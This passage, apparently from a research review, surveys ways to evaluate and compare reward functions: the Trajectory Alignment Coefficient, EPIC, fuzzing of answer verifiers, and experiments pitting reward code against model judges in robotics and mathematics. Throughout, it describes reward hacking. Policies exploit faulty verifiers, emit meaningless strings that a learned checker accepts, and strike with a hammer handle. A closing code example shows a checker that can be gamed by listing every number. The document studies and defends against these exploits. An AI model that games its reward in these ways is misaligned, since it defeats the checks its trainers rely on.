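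Eleven people with experience in reinforcement learning repeatedly chose between two reward functions. They could also watch videos of 12 episodes ranked from best to worst. With no other help, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Three made no mistakes, but more than half did no better than chance. One participant said it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess" the outcome.

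The participants were experts, and the reward they examined was far shorter than most of Eureka's, so the result is strong evidence against the idea that people can evaluate a reward because they can read it. However, the study was small and covered only one deliberately tricky task. Participants also had to predict which reward would train better, which is harder than the problem a designer faces when an agent is already misbehaving.

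### Measuring agreement with a person's ranking

In the same study, some rounds added a number that the researchers call the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is a record of what an agent did, such as one episode. A person ranks several trajectories, software computes the return of each one, and the coefficient measures how well the two orders agree:

(P − Q) ÷ √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)].

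P is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's ranking and under the reward, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

The paper gives an example with a self-driving car. A safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0, and a crash −50. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward ranks this policy above staying parked, but most people would not. The reward's ranking matches people's on the other five of the six possible pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67.

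Participants chose the better reward 93% of the time with the coefficient, and 95% of the time with the coefficient and a chart of the two rankings. They also reported a lower mental workload. But the coefficient had an unusual advantage because the 12 episodes were ranked by the task's own measure of success, which is more reliable than a real person's ranking would be. The researchers used that same measure to decide which reward trained better agents.

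A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), asked 11 practitioners to design a reward instead of choosing one. They set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. All of them saw 15 pairs of clips, which clip in each pair an expert preferred, and the return of each clip under the current weights. Six also saw the coefficient.

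Agents trained on those six participants' final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was only just statistically significant. The average and standard error for the group of five are what one would get if one reward always worked and four never did, so one more success in that group would have narrowed the gap considerably. Participants without the coefficient adjusted the weights about 50 times on average, and those with it about 44 times, so the coefficient did not save much work.

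This is an encouraging sign that people can correct a reward before they train anything. Both groups could look up which pairs the current weights ranked wrongly, and the coefficient summarized those mistakes in a number they could try to improve.

The coefficient depends on which episodes are chosen. If none of them shows the robot arm hovering, a reward that favours hovering can still score 1. Muslimani and colleagues recommend collecting varied behaviour, for example from agents partly trained with different rewards. In Hungry-Thirsty, 12 well-chosen episodes gave nearly the same results as 1,200, but a task with more ways to fail would probably need more than 12.

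### Comparing two rewards without training a policy

A designer who has a reward function known to be good can use EPIC to measure how far another one departs from it. Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced EPIC in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2021). It needs no trained policy and ignores differences that come only from potential-based shaping or from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant.

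EPIC first rewrites each reward R in a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for randomly drawn states and actions, and E is the average over these draws. If R contains a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the added part cancels it exactly. EPIC then takes a sample of moves and computes the correlation ρ between the standard forms of the two rewards. The distance between them is

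√[(1 − ρ) ÷ 2],

which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

In the corridor example, the EPIC distance between `goal_only` and `progress` is 0, because one is a shaped version of the other. The distance between `goal_only` and `progress_edited` is only about 0.05 if all squares count equally, even though the edit makes the best policy pace beside the goal forever. EPIC averages over individual moves, and the extra reward on each move is small. But an agent can collect that reward without limit. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient would detect the problem if the ranked episodes included one of an agent pacing near the goal, but not otherwise.

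Muslimani and colleagues point out that EPIC also needs a correct reward to compare against, which designers of new tasks seldom have. EPIC could still be useful for comparing one revision of a reward with the next. If a language model's output describes a revision as only rescaling the reward, a distance clearly above 0 would show that the revision changed the reward in some other way.

### Attacking a verifier before training

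Verifiers can be tested with fuzzing, a method software engineers already use, which means feeding a program large numbers of strange inputs to see which ones it handles wrongly. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to verifiers for mathematical answers, small Python programs, and tool calls, which are short structured messages a model sends to make other software do something, such as schedule a meeting.

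Ray starts with simple tasks and their correct answers, then generates answers with known types of flaws. A mathematical response might mention the right number and then give a different final answer. A Python program might print the expected result without computing it. A deliberately faulty verifier and a stricter one both check each answer, and software records every case that only the faulty verifier accepts. These cases help identify the check that the faulty verifier is missing.

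The faulty verifiers make ordinary programming mistakes, such as accepting the first number in a response or ignoring the values in a tool call. Ray then adds the missing checks one at a time and counts the wrong answers that still get through:

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted at first | Wrong answers accepted after each added check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 100 of 120 | Require a marked final answer: 28; reject contradictory answers: 28; compare numbers strictly: 0 |
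| Tool calls | 437 of 500 | Check the tool's name: 374; check the values: 187; reject extra fields: 124; reject duplicate fields: 62; require the exact format: 0 |
| Python programs | 55 of 100 | Check the returned value instead of printed text: 26; add hidden tests: 0 |

This covers detecting, locating and correcting a fault before any training. However, the counts depend on the order of the checks. The check that rejects contradictory answers appears useless only because the marker requirement was applied first and had already removed the cases that check would have caught.

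The strict verifiers' perfect scores are expected, because Ray chose the faults and wrote the checks that remove them, so the tests on existing software are more informative. Math-verify, an open-source checker, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the right number without stating it as the final answer. Whether that is a bug depends on what the designer wants to count as an answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60 wrong answers and all 40 correct ones, but it could read only 76 of the 100 responses, compared with 90 for Math-verify. Its strictness could easily lead it to reject correct answers in a more varied set.

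A third tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls, but only because it could not read any of them. Ray rightly does not treat this result as evidence of how well jsonschema checks calls it can read. Anyone who reports how many wrong answers a verifier rejects should also report how many answers it could read.

Ray then simulated training with a simple program that learns which answer templates earn the most reward. With the faulty mathematics verifier, the average reward reached 0.97 while only 17% of answers were correct. With the strict verifier, reward and accuracy were both 0.91. In another test, random search found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials. The templates came from a fixed list that included exploits, so a real language model might need more attempts, but a policy in training makes many thousands of them.

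### Which tests also work on a judge

Most of these tests need only a reward value for a given behaviour, so in principle they apply to any form of reward. The forms differ in the resources each test takes and in what a person can do with the result.

| Test | On reward code | On a judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log the parts of the reward | Exact, if the program names its parts | Possible if the judge scores each criterion, but the total may not follow from those scores |
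| Recompute rewards for old episodes | Takes seconds and gives the same result every time | Needs new calls, and scores may vary between runs |
| Compare with a person's ranking | Works | Works, and needs no access to the judge's reasoning |
| Measure the EPIC distance | Works if a correct reward exists | Needs a description or image of every random move, and very many calls |
| Fuzz with flawed behaviour | Works, and can point to the missing check | Finds exploits, but people may have to label the cases and no single line is at fault |

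Comparison with a person's ranking is the best candidate for checking a judge. For 12 episodes of 200 steps, it takes 2,400 calls to the judge if each step is scored separately, and 12 if each episode is scored as a whole. A designer could compute the coefficient for two judge prompts and keep the better one, as the Lunar Lander participants did with weights. Muslimani and colleagues also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient, which avoids adjusting weights by hand. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, these models captured different driving styles better than models trained with the usual preference loss.

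Researchers have also fuzzed judges, but repairs to a judge are less dependable than repairs to code. Once Ray's Python verifier ignores printed text, printing the expected result can no longer fool it. The retrained judges in Gupta and Joshi's survey resisted known exploits, but a new search still found others. A new prompt or more training makes an exploit less likely to work, and measuring how much less requires attacking the judge again.

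## What happens when both forms are tried on the same tasks

Comparing results from separate papers tells us little about which form of reward trains better agents, because the tasks, models and budgets all differ. A few experiments remove some of these differences by running both forms on the same tasks. In robotics, code has done better in some comparisons and the same or worse in others, and the best results have come from using both. In mathematics, hand-written rules and model verifiers fail in opposite ways, which is also a reason to combine them.

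### Nine rewards for ten robot tasks

The fullest comparison is in CoRe, where Ni and colleagues trained simulated robots on ten tasks with nine different rewards. Seven tasks came from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a robot arm handles rigid objects such as drawers and buttons. The other three came from the SoftGym benchmark and involved folding a cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water without spilling it.

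GPT-4.1 mini wrote the reward code for Eureka and Text2Reward. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged images for RL-VLM-F, which learns a reward from comparisons, and for ERL-VLM, which learns one from ratings. PrefVLM also learns from comparisons, but a smaller model makes the comparisons with some help from people. CoRe, the researchers' own method, combines code with a learned reward. All policies used the same learning algorithm and settings.

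| Reward | Meta-World success | Cloth | Rope | Water | Cost of model calls | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eureka | 75.5% | −0.19 | 16.2 | −38.8 | $0.03 | 1.9 |
| Text2Reward | 74.2% | −0.22 | 17.4 | −43.7 | $0.02 | 5.7 |
| RL-VLM-F | 56.8% | −0.12 | 17.9 | −36.4 | $0.79 | 6.7 |
| ERL-VLM | 37.0% | −0.22 | 18.1 | −202.4 | $0.55 | 5.8 |
| PrefVLM | 18.6% | −0.18 | 20.5 | −86.9 | Not given | 1.8 |
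| CLIP similarity | 4.8% | −0.52 | 15.0 | −299.4 | Not given | 2.6 |
| CoRe | 99.0% | −0.10 | 20.6 | −30.0 | $0.37 | 2.2 |
| Success check alone | 69.6% | −0.04 | 18.6 | −67.9 | None | Not given |
| Benchmark's dense reward | 99.3% | −0.08 | 18.1 | −18.3 | None | Not given |

(The cloth, rope and water columns give the total benchmark reward per episode, so higher is better. Costs and hours are averages over the ten tasks.)

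On rigid objects, both code methods beat every method that relied on a judge alone. Much of their lead over RL-VLM-F comes from one task, pressing a button, where RL-VLM-F never succeeded. Without that task, RL-VLM-F's average rises to 66%, compared with 77% for Eureka. On the hammer task, RL-VLM-F succeeded 73% of the time, while the two code methods succeeded about a third of the time. RL-VLM-F also did slightly better than both code methods on cloth, rope and water.

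The success check did surprisingly well for a sparse reward. One likely reason is that the researchers started the robot's hand closer to the objects, so an untrained agent had a better chance of succeeding by luck. This change also makes the Meta-World tasks a fairly weak test of whether a reward can guide an agent from scratch.

Reward code needed far fewer model calls, but at these prices that saves less than a dollar per task. The difference in training time matters more. Eureka's 1.9 hours seems too short for a full search, since the search produced 20 programs and one ordinary training run took about an hour. The candidates presumably trained briefly or in parallel.

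Ni and colleagues then rebuilt five of the tasks to match a real workspace, retrained the policies in simulation and ran them on a real arm, with 20 attempts per task:

| Reward | Open drawer | Turn dial | Hammer nail | Cloth, error | Rope, share of full length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eureka | 70% | 45% | 0% | 7.3 cm | 69% |
| Text2Reward | 75% | 45% | 25% | 7.0 cm | 42% |
| RL-VLM-F | 65% | 45% | 35% | 4.9 cm | 73% |
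| ERL-VLM | 80% | 0% | 0% | 5.2 cm | 53% |
| CoRe | 90% | 70% | 80% | 3.2 cm | 84% |

On the three rigid tasks, reward code did no better than RL-VLM-F. Text2Reward and RL-VLM-F both averaged 48%, and Eureka averaged 38%. This test did not include the button task, which was RL-VLM-F's worst. With 20 attempts, a difference of 10 points is only two attempts.

### How CoRe uses the same judgements twice

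While the policy trains, CoRe selects random pairs of short clips from the robot's stored experience at regular intervals for Gemini to compare. Gemini receives three frames from each clip, along with pictures of the task before and after completion. It estimates the progress in each frame, then picks the better clip or makes no choice.

The first use of these comparisons is to select reward code. GPT-4.1 mini writes four programs at a time. The software adds up the reward each program would have given over each clip and keeps the program that agrees with Gemini's choices most often. This method resembles the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient but uses a model's comparisons instead of a person's ranking. It needs no new training run.

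The second use is to train an image network, which supplies a reward called the residual reward. The network learns from the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, plus a term that uses Gemini's progress estimates. Suppose Gemini rates the three frames of a clip 0.3, 0.6 and 1. The software spreads these ratings over all 20 steps of the clip and turns them into weights that add up to 1. The extra term pushes the network to distribute its reward over the clip in similar proportions, so that the last steps get more than the first. When the network was used alone, removing this term lowered its average success on Meta-World from 59% to 42%.

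The training loss contains only the network's own rewards, so the network is more like a separate estimate of the reward than a correction to the code, although the term "residual" suggests that it learns what the code has missed.

CoRe limits the code's reward and the network's reward to between −0.5 and 0.5 each, then adds them. People can read and change the code, but it doesn't fully determine the final reward, because the network's part can cancel the code's part completely at any step.

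Gemini's comparisons were not especially accurate. It picked the clip that had got further with the task in 51.5% of comparisons, picked the wrong clip in 15%, and did not choose in the remaining 33.5%. With single images, it was right 41.6% of the time. Clips also carry more information per comparison, and CoRe used 500 comparisons for each Meta-World task, while RL-VLM-F used 5,000.

### The hammer handle

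The hammer task shows why Ni and colleagues stopped choosing reward code by task success. The robot has to pick up a hammer and drive a nail into a block. In their example, the reward code has one component for using the hammer properly and one for the position of the nail. A search like Eureka's selects a program that gives nearly all the weight to the nail's position, because that program trains the policy with the highest success, even though the policy hits the nail with the handle.

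In an invented example, the robot strikes with the hammer's handle in one clip and earns 0.1 for the hammer component and 0.6 for the nail. In another, it strikes with the head and earns 0.8 and 0.5. A program with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 gives the handle clip 0.55 and the head clip 0.53. A second program with equal weights gives them 0.35 and 0.65. If Gemini ranks the head clip higher, only the second program matches that ranking, and CoRe would count this pair in that program's favour.

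This works only if Gemini chooses clips that use the hammer's head over clips that use its handle. The task described in its prompt is to hammer the nail in completely with a red hammer, with no mention of the handle. Its instructions are to choose the clip whose last frame is closer to the finished task and to consider only how far the task has progressed. The only clue about technique is the picture of the finished task. So the method moves the specification from a success check to a prompt and a picture, and someone has to make sure they contain what matters.

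The reported success rates don't show whether the robot used the head, either. Ni and colleagues attribute the plain success reward's results on this task to blows with the handle, so the benchmark must count such blows as successes. CoRe's 98% could in principle include some too. CoRe also chooses its first program by task success, before any comparisons exist.

### Code alone, the network alone, and both

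To separate the contributions of the two parts, the researchers trained policies with each part on its own:

| Task | Code alone | Network alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kick a ball into a goal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sweep a cube into a hole | 93% | 94% | 97% |
| Open a drawer | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Press a button | 59% | 9% | 100% |
| Turn a dial | 89% | 36% | 98% |
| Hammer a nail | 54% | 49% | 98% |
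| Insert a peg | 88% | 36% | 100% |
| Fold a cloth | −0.32 | −0.14 | −0.10 |
| Straighten a rope | 18.6 | 19.0 | 20.6 |
| Move a glass of water | −35.8 | −33.2 | −30.0 |

Code did better on five of the seven rigid tasks. The network did clearly better on cloth, but its lead on rope and water was small. Gemini's comparisons selected the reward programs, so the code results don't measure the effect of code alone. Code averaged 53% on the rigid tasks before the first selection and 83% after four rounds. Eureka wrote the same number of programs but chose them by task success, and it reached 75.5%. Selection by preference may explain this difference, but the two methods also differed in other ways.

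The most striking results are for the button and the hammer, where combining two mediocre rewards produced nearly perfect policies. Ni and colleagues think that the code leads the robot to relevant behaviour early on, so that the clips show something worth comparing and the network can learn the details that the code leaves out.

Replacing the models with stronger ones helped much less. On the hammer task, using reward code written by GPT-5.4 raised success from 54.0% to 54.7% at nine times the cost. Training the network on comparisons from Gemini 3 Flash raised success from 49.3% to 62.6% at six times the cost. This was only one task, but the results suggest that neither part's weaknesses come mainly from using small, cheap models.

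### How much depends on the set-up

CoRe's results are a poor basis for ranking code against judges in general. The code read exact positions from the simulator, while the judges had to work from images. The researchers made the robot arm invisible in these images, which helps a judge see the object but hides what the hand is doing. Each result averages only three training runs. The researchers' own method performed best, but Eureka's search used four programs per round instead of its usual 16, and one of the researchers gave Text2Reward its human feedback.

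A second comparison suggests how much such choices matter. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran Text2Reward and RL-VLM-F on six Meta-World tasks, with five training runs each, using the open vision-language model InternVL3-78B. Text2Reward averaged 63.4% and RL-VLM-F 65.1%, so reward code had no advantage.

The two papers' results differ even more on individual tasks. On the football task, Text2Reward succeeded 97% of the time in CoRe and 9% of the time in SPEAR. On the drawer task, RL-VLM-F succeeded 100% of the time in CoRe and 34% in SPEAR. These differences between two tests of the same method are larger than most differences between methods within either paper.

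The football result may depend on which quantities the reward code could read. Wu and colleagues allow SPEAR's own reward code to use only quantities that a real robot could measure, such as distances between objects, and not the goal's coordinates in the simulator. They do not specify whether the same restriction applied to Text2Reward. If it did, the program would have had to reward shots at a goal without access to the goal's location.

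An older study, *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024), supports the same conclusion. It compared four kinds of reward on web pages, the word game Wordle, NetHack and Meta-World, with ten training runs per result. Only a network trained on a language model's comparisons worked in all four settings. Scores the model gave directly did almost as well on the short web tasks but much worse in NetHack, and similarity between embeddings did worst overall. The performance of reward code depended heavily on whether the environment provided named quantities for it to read, and code written with enough knowledge of the environment could match the network.

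### Code first, comparisons later

SPEAR uses the two forms in sequence rather than adding them together. A robot moves at random at first, and a reward network learns very little from comparing two clips of that movement. A vision-language model therefore writes a simple reward program to start with, which might reward the robot's hand for approaching a drawer handle. Meanwhile, SPEAR collects comparisons and trains a reward network on them. Once the program's reward stops rising, the network's reward replaces it completely.

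The program only has to get the robot to the right area, so a poor description of the task matters less. Mistakes in the program can still affect which behaviour the network learns from, but the robot stops receiving reward for them after the switch.

SPEAR averaged 88.9% on the six tasks. The program accounts for only part of this result, because the system also picks pairs of images that the model can probably tell apart and mixes in random actions after the switch to keep the robot exploring. In a separate test with a simulated judge, success was 25% with neither the program nor the random actions, 67% with only the program, 74% with only the random actions, and 88% with both.

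On one task, opening a window, Text2Reward's code did slightly better than SPEAR (87.7% against 84.9%). Wu and colleagues explain that distances between objects describe this task well, so the comparisons could add little.

They also trained a real robot arm from scratch on three tasks, without a simulator. Learning levelled off after 12,600 to 18,200 steps of about a second each, or roughly three and a half to five hours of movement, and took 500 to 720 comparisons. A person had to put the object back after every 50 steps. They report no success rates for these policies, but the experiment shows that a method combining code and comparisons can need little enough data to train on hardware.

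### Rules and models as verifiers in mathematics

The comparison is cleaner in mathematics, because both kinds of verifier receive the same text. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested programs that compare a language model's final answer with a reference answer. These programs almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected many right ones. For example, a program may reject 45° because the reference answer is written as π/4.

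The simplest of the three rule-based programs tested, which mostly compares text, recognised 86% of right answers on average. This matches the headline figure for rules. The other two programs, which can interpret mathematical notation, averaged 92% to 93%. All three did worse on harder questions, and they recognised only 35% to 58% of right answers on a set of science questions.

Huang and colleagues therefore built a hybrid. The rules check each answer first, and a small language model checks only the answers the rules reject. They tried a general model, one that another team had trained to check answers, and one they fine-tuned themselves for the same task. The table gives the best score from each training run. The first two columns are averages over six mathematics tests, one for each of two sets of training questions.

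| Verifier | Mathematics, DeepScaleR questions | Mathematics, Skywork-OR1 questions | Science test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules and general model | 57.3 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Rules and another team's checker | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules and their own fine-tuned checker | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The general model recovered 2.3 points and made training take about 26% longer. The fine-tuned checker should have done better still. It recognised 62% of the correct answers among the difficult ones that the rules had rejected, compared with 49% before fine-tuning, and the answers it accepted were more often correct.

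But after about 450 training steps, the policy began producing meaningless strings that this checker accepted. The measured reward rose sharply while accuracy, as estimated by GPT-4o, collapsed. The 55.6 in the table is the best score from before the collapse. On the science questions, the same thing happened after about 200 steps, and the model never scored higher than it had before training.

Accuracy on a fixed set of answers was therefore a poor guide to which checkers the policy would exploit during training. Deliberate attacks were a better guide, though imperfect. The researchers wrote 13 kinds of misleading answer and tried them on each model. Their own checker was easy to fool, but so were the general model and the other team's checker, neither of which the policy exploited. The researchers suspect that the policy was not capable enough to find these flaws. If so, a stronger policy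 might have exploited those hybrids as well.

One type of checker, which gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning, resisted both the attacks and the training. The main attacks fooled it about 1% of the time at most. When the researchers used it in a hybrid, the measured reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's estimate, and accuracy on a competition mathematics test was still rising at the end of the run. A person can read a checker's written explanation, but in this case the policy could apparently manipulate it too.

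The study is only indirect evidence about reward code written by language models, because people wrote its rules. It shows that a program can be very hard to fool and still reject too many correct answers. If a language model wrote the checker, it might cover more ways of expressing an answer, or it might introduce loopholes that careful programmers would have avoided.

### Choosing a reward for each question

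*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a library of reward tools and has GPT-5 pick one for each training question. If no tool fits, the system adds one. It either has a language model write a Python checker, for example to compare final answers or run unit tests, or downloads a reward network published online.

They trained two language models on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and conversation. The scores are averages over nine tests:

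| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 37.8 | 29.1 |
| SkyCritic, a single learned judge | 34.1 | 39.1 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 39.9 | 45.9 |
| One reward per task, chosen by people | 33.6 | 44.4 |
| RLAR | 41.7 | 47.2 |

The paper reports gains of 10.4% and 61.9% relative to the scores before training, or 3.9 and 18.0 points. RLAR leads GPT-5 as a judge by less than two points for both models, so the reduction in compute is arguably the stronger result, since RLAR used about 24 million tokens instead of 120 million and 72 hours of processor time instead of 288.

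Two mathematics tests account for 63% of Qwen's gain. One of them requires answers in a particular format, and Qwen's score on it rose from 32% to 94%. Training with three of the learned scorers reduced the same score to zero, because they rewarded answers in the format of the other test. Some of Qwen's gain from RLAR therefore probably comes from learning to format its answers correctly. This is an advantage of checking answers with a program, but a smaller one than improving mathematical ability.

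It is also unclear how much the scripts contributed. Scores in mathematics and programming fell when Feng and colleagues disabled script writing, but according to their count of tool use, learned scorers handled 96.4% of the training examples. The appendix with this count also covers tasks absent from the main results, such as filling gaps in essays, so the count may describe a different mixture of questions.

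The system wrote 118 scripts, of which 112 ran. To test this, the software loaded each script, called it once with a made-up question, response and reference answer, and confirmed that it returned a number without an error. The following script, an invented example in the style of RLAR's tools, would pass:

```python
import re

def compute_number_match(prompt, candidate_response, reference_response):
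    numbers = re.findall(r"-?\d+", candidate_response)
    return float(reference_response.strip() in numbers)
```

The code is short and readable and runs without errors, but it has the kind of fault Ray's fuzzing looks for. If the answer is 42, a model could earn a reward of 1.0 by listing every number from 1 to 100.
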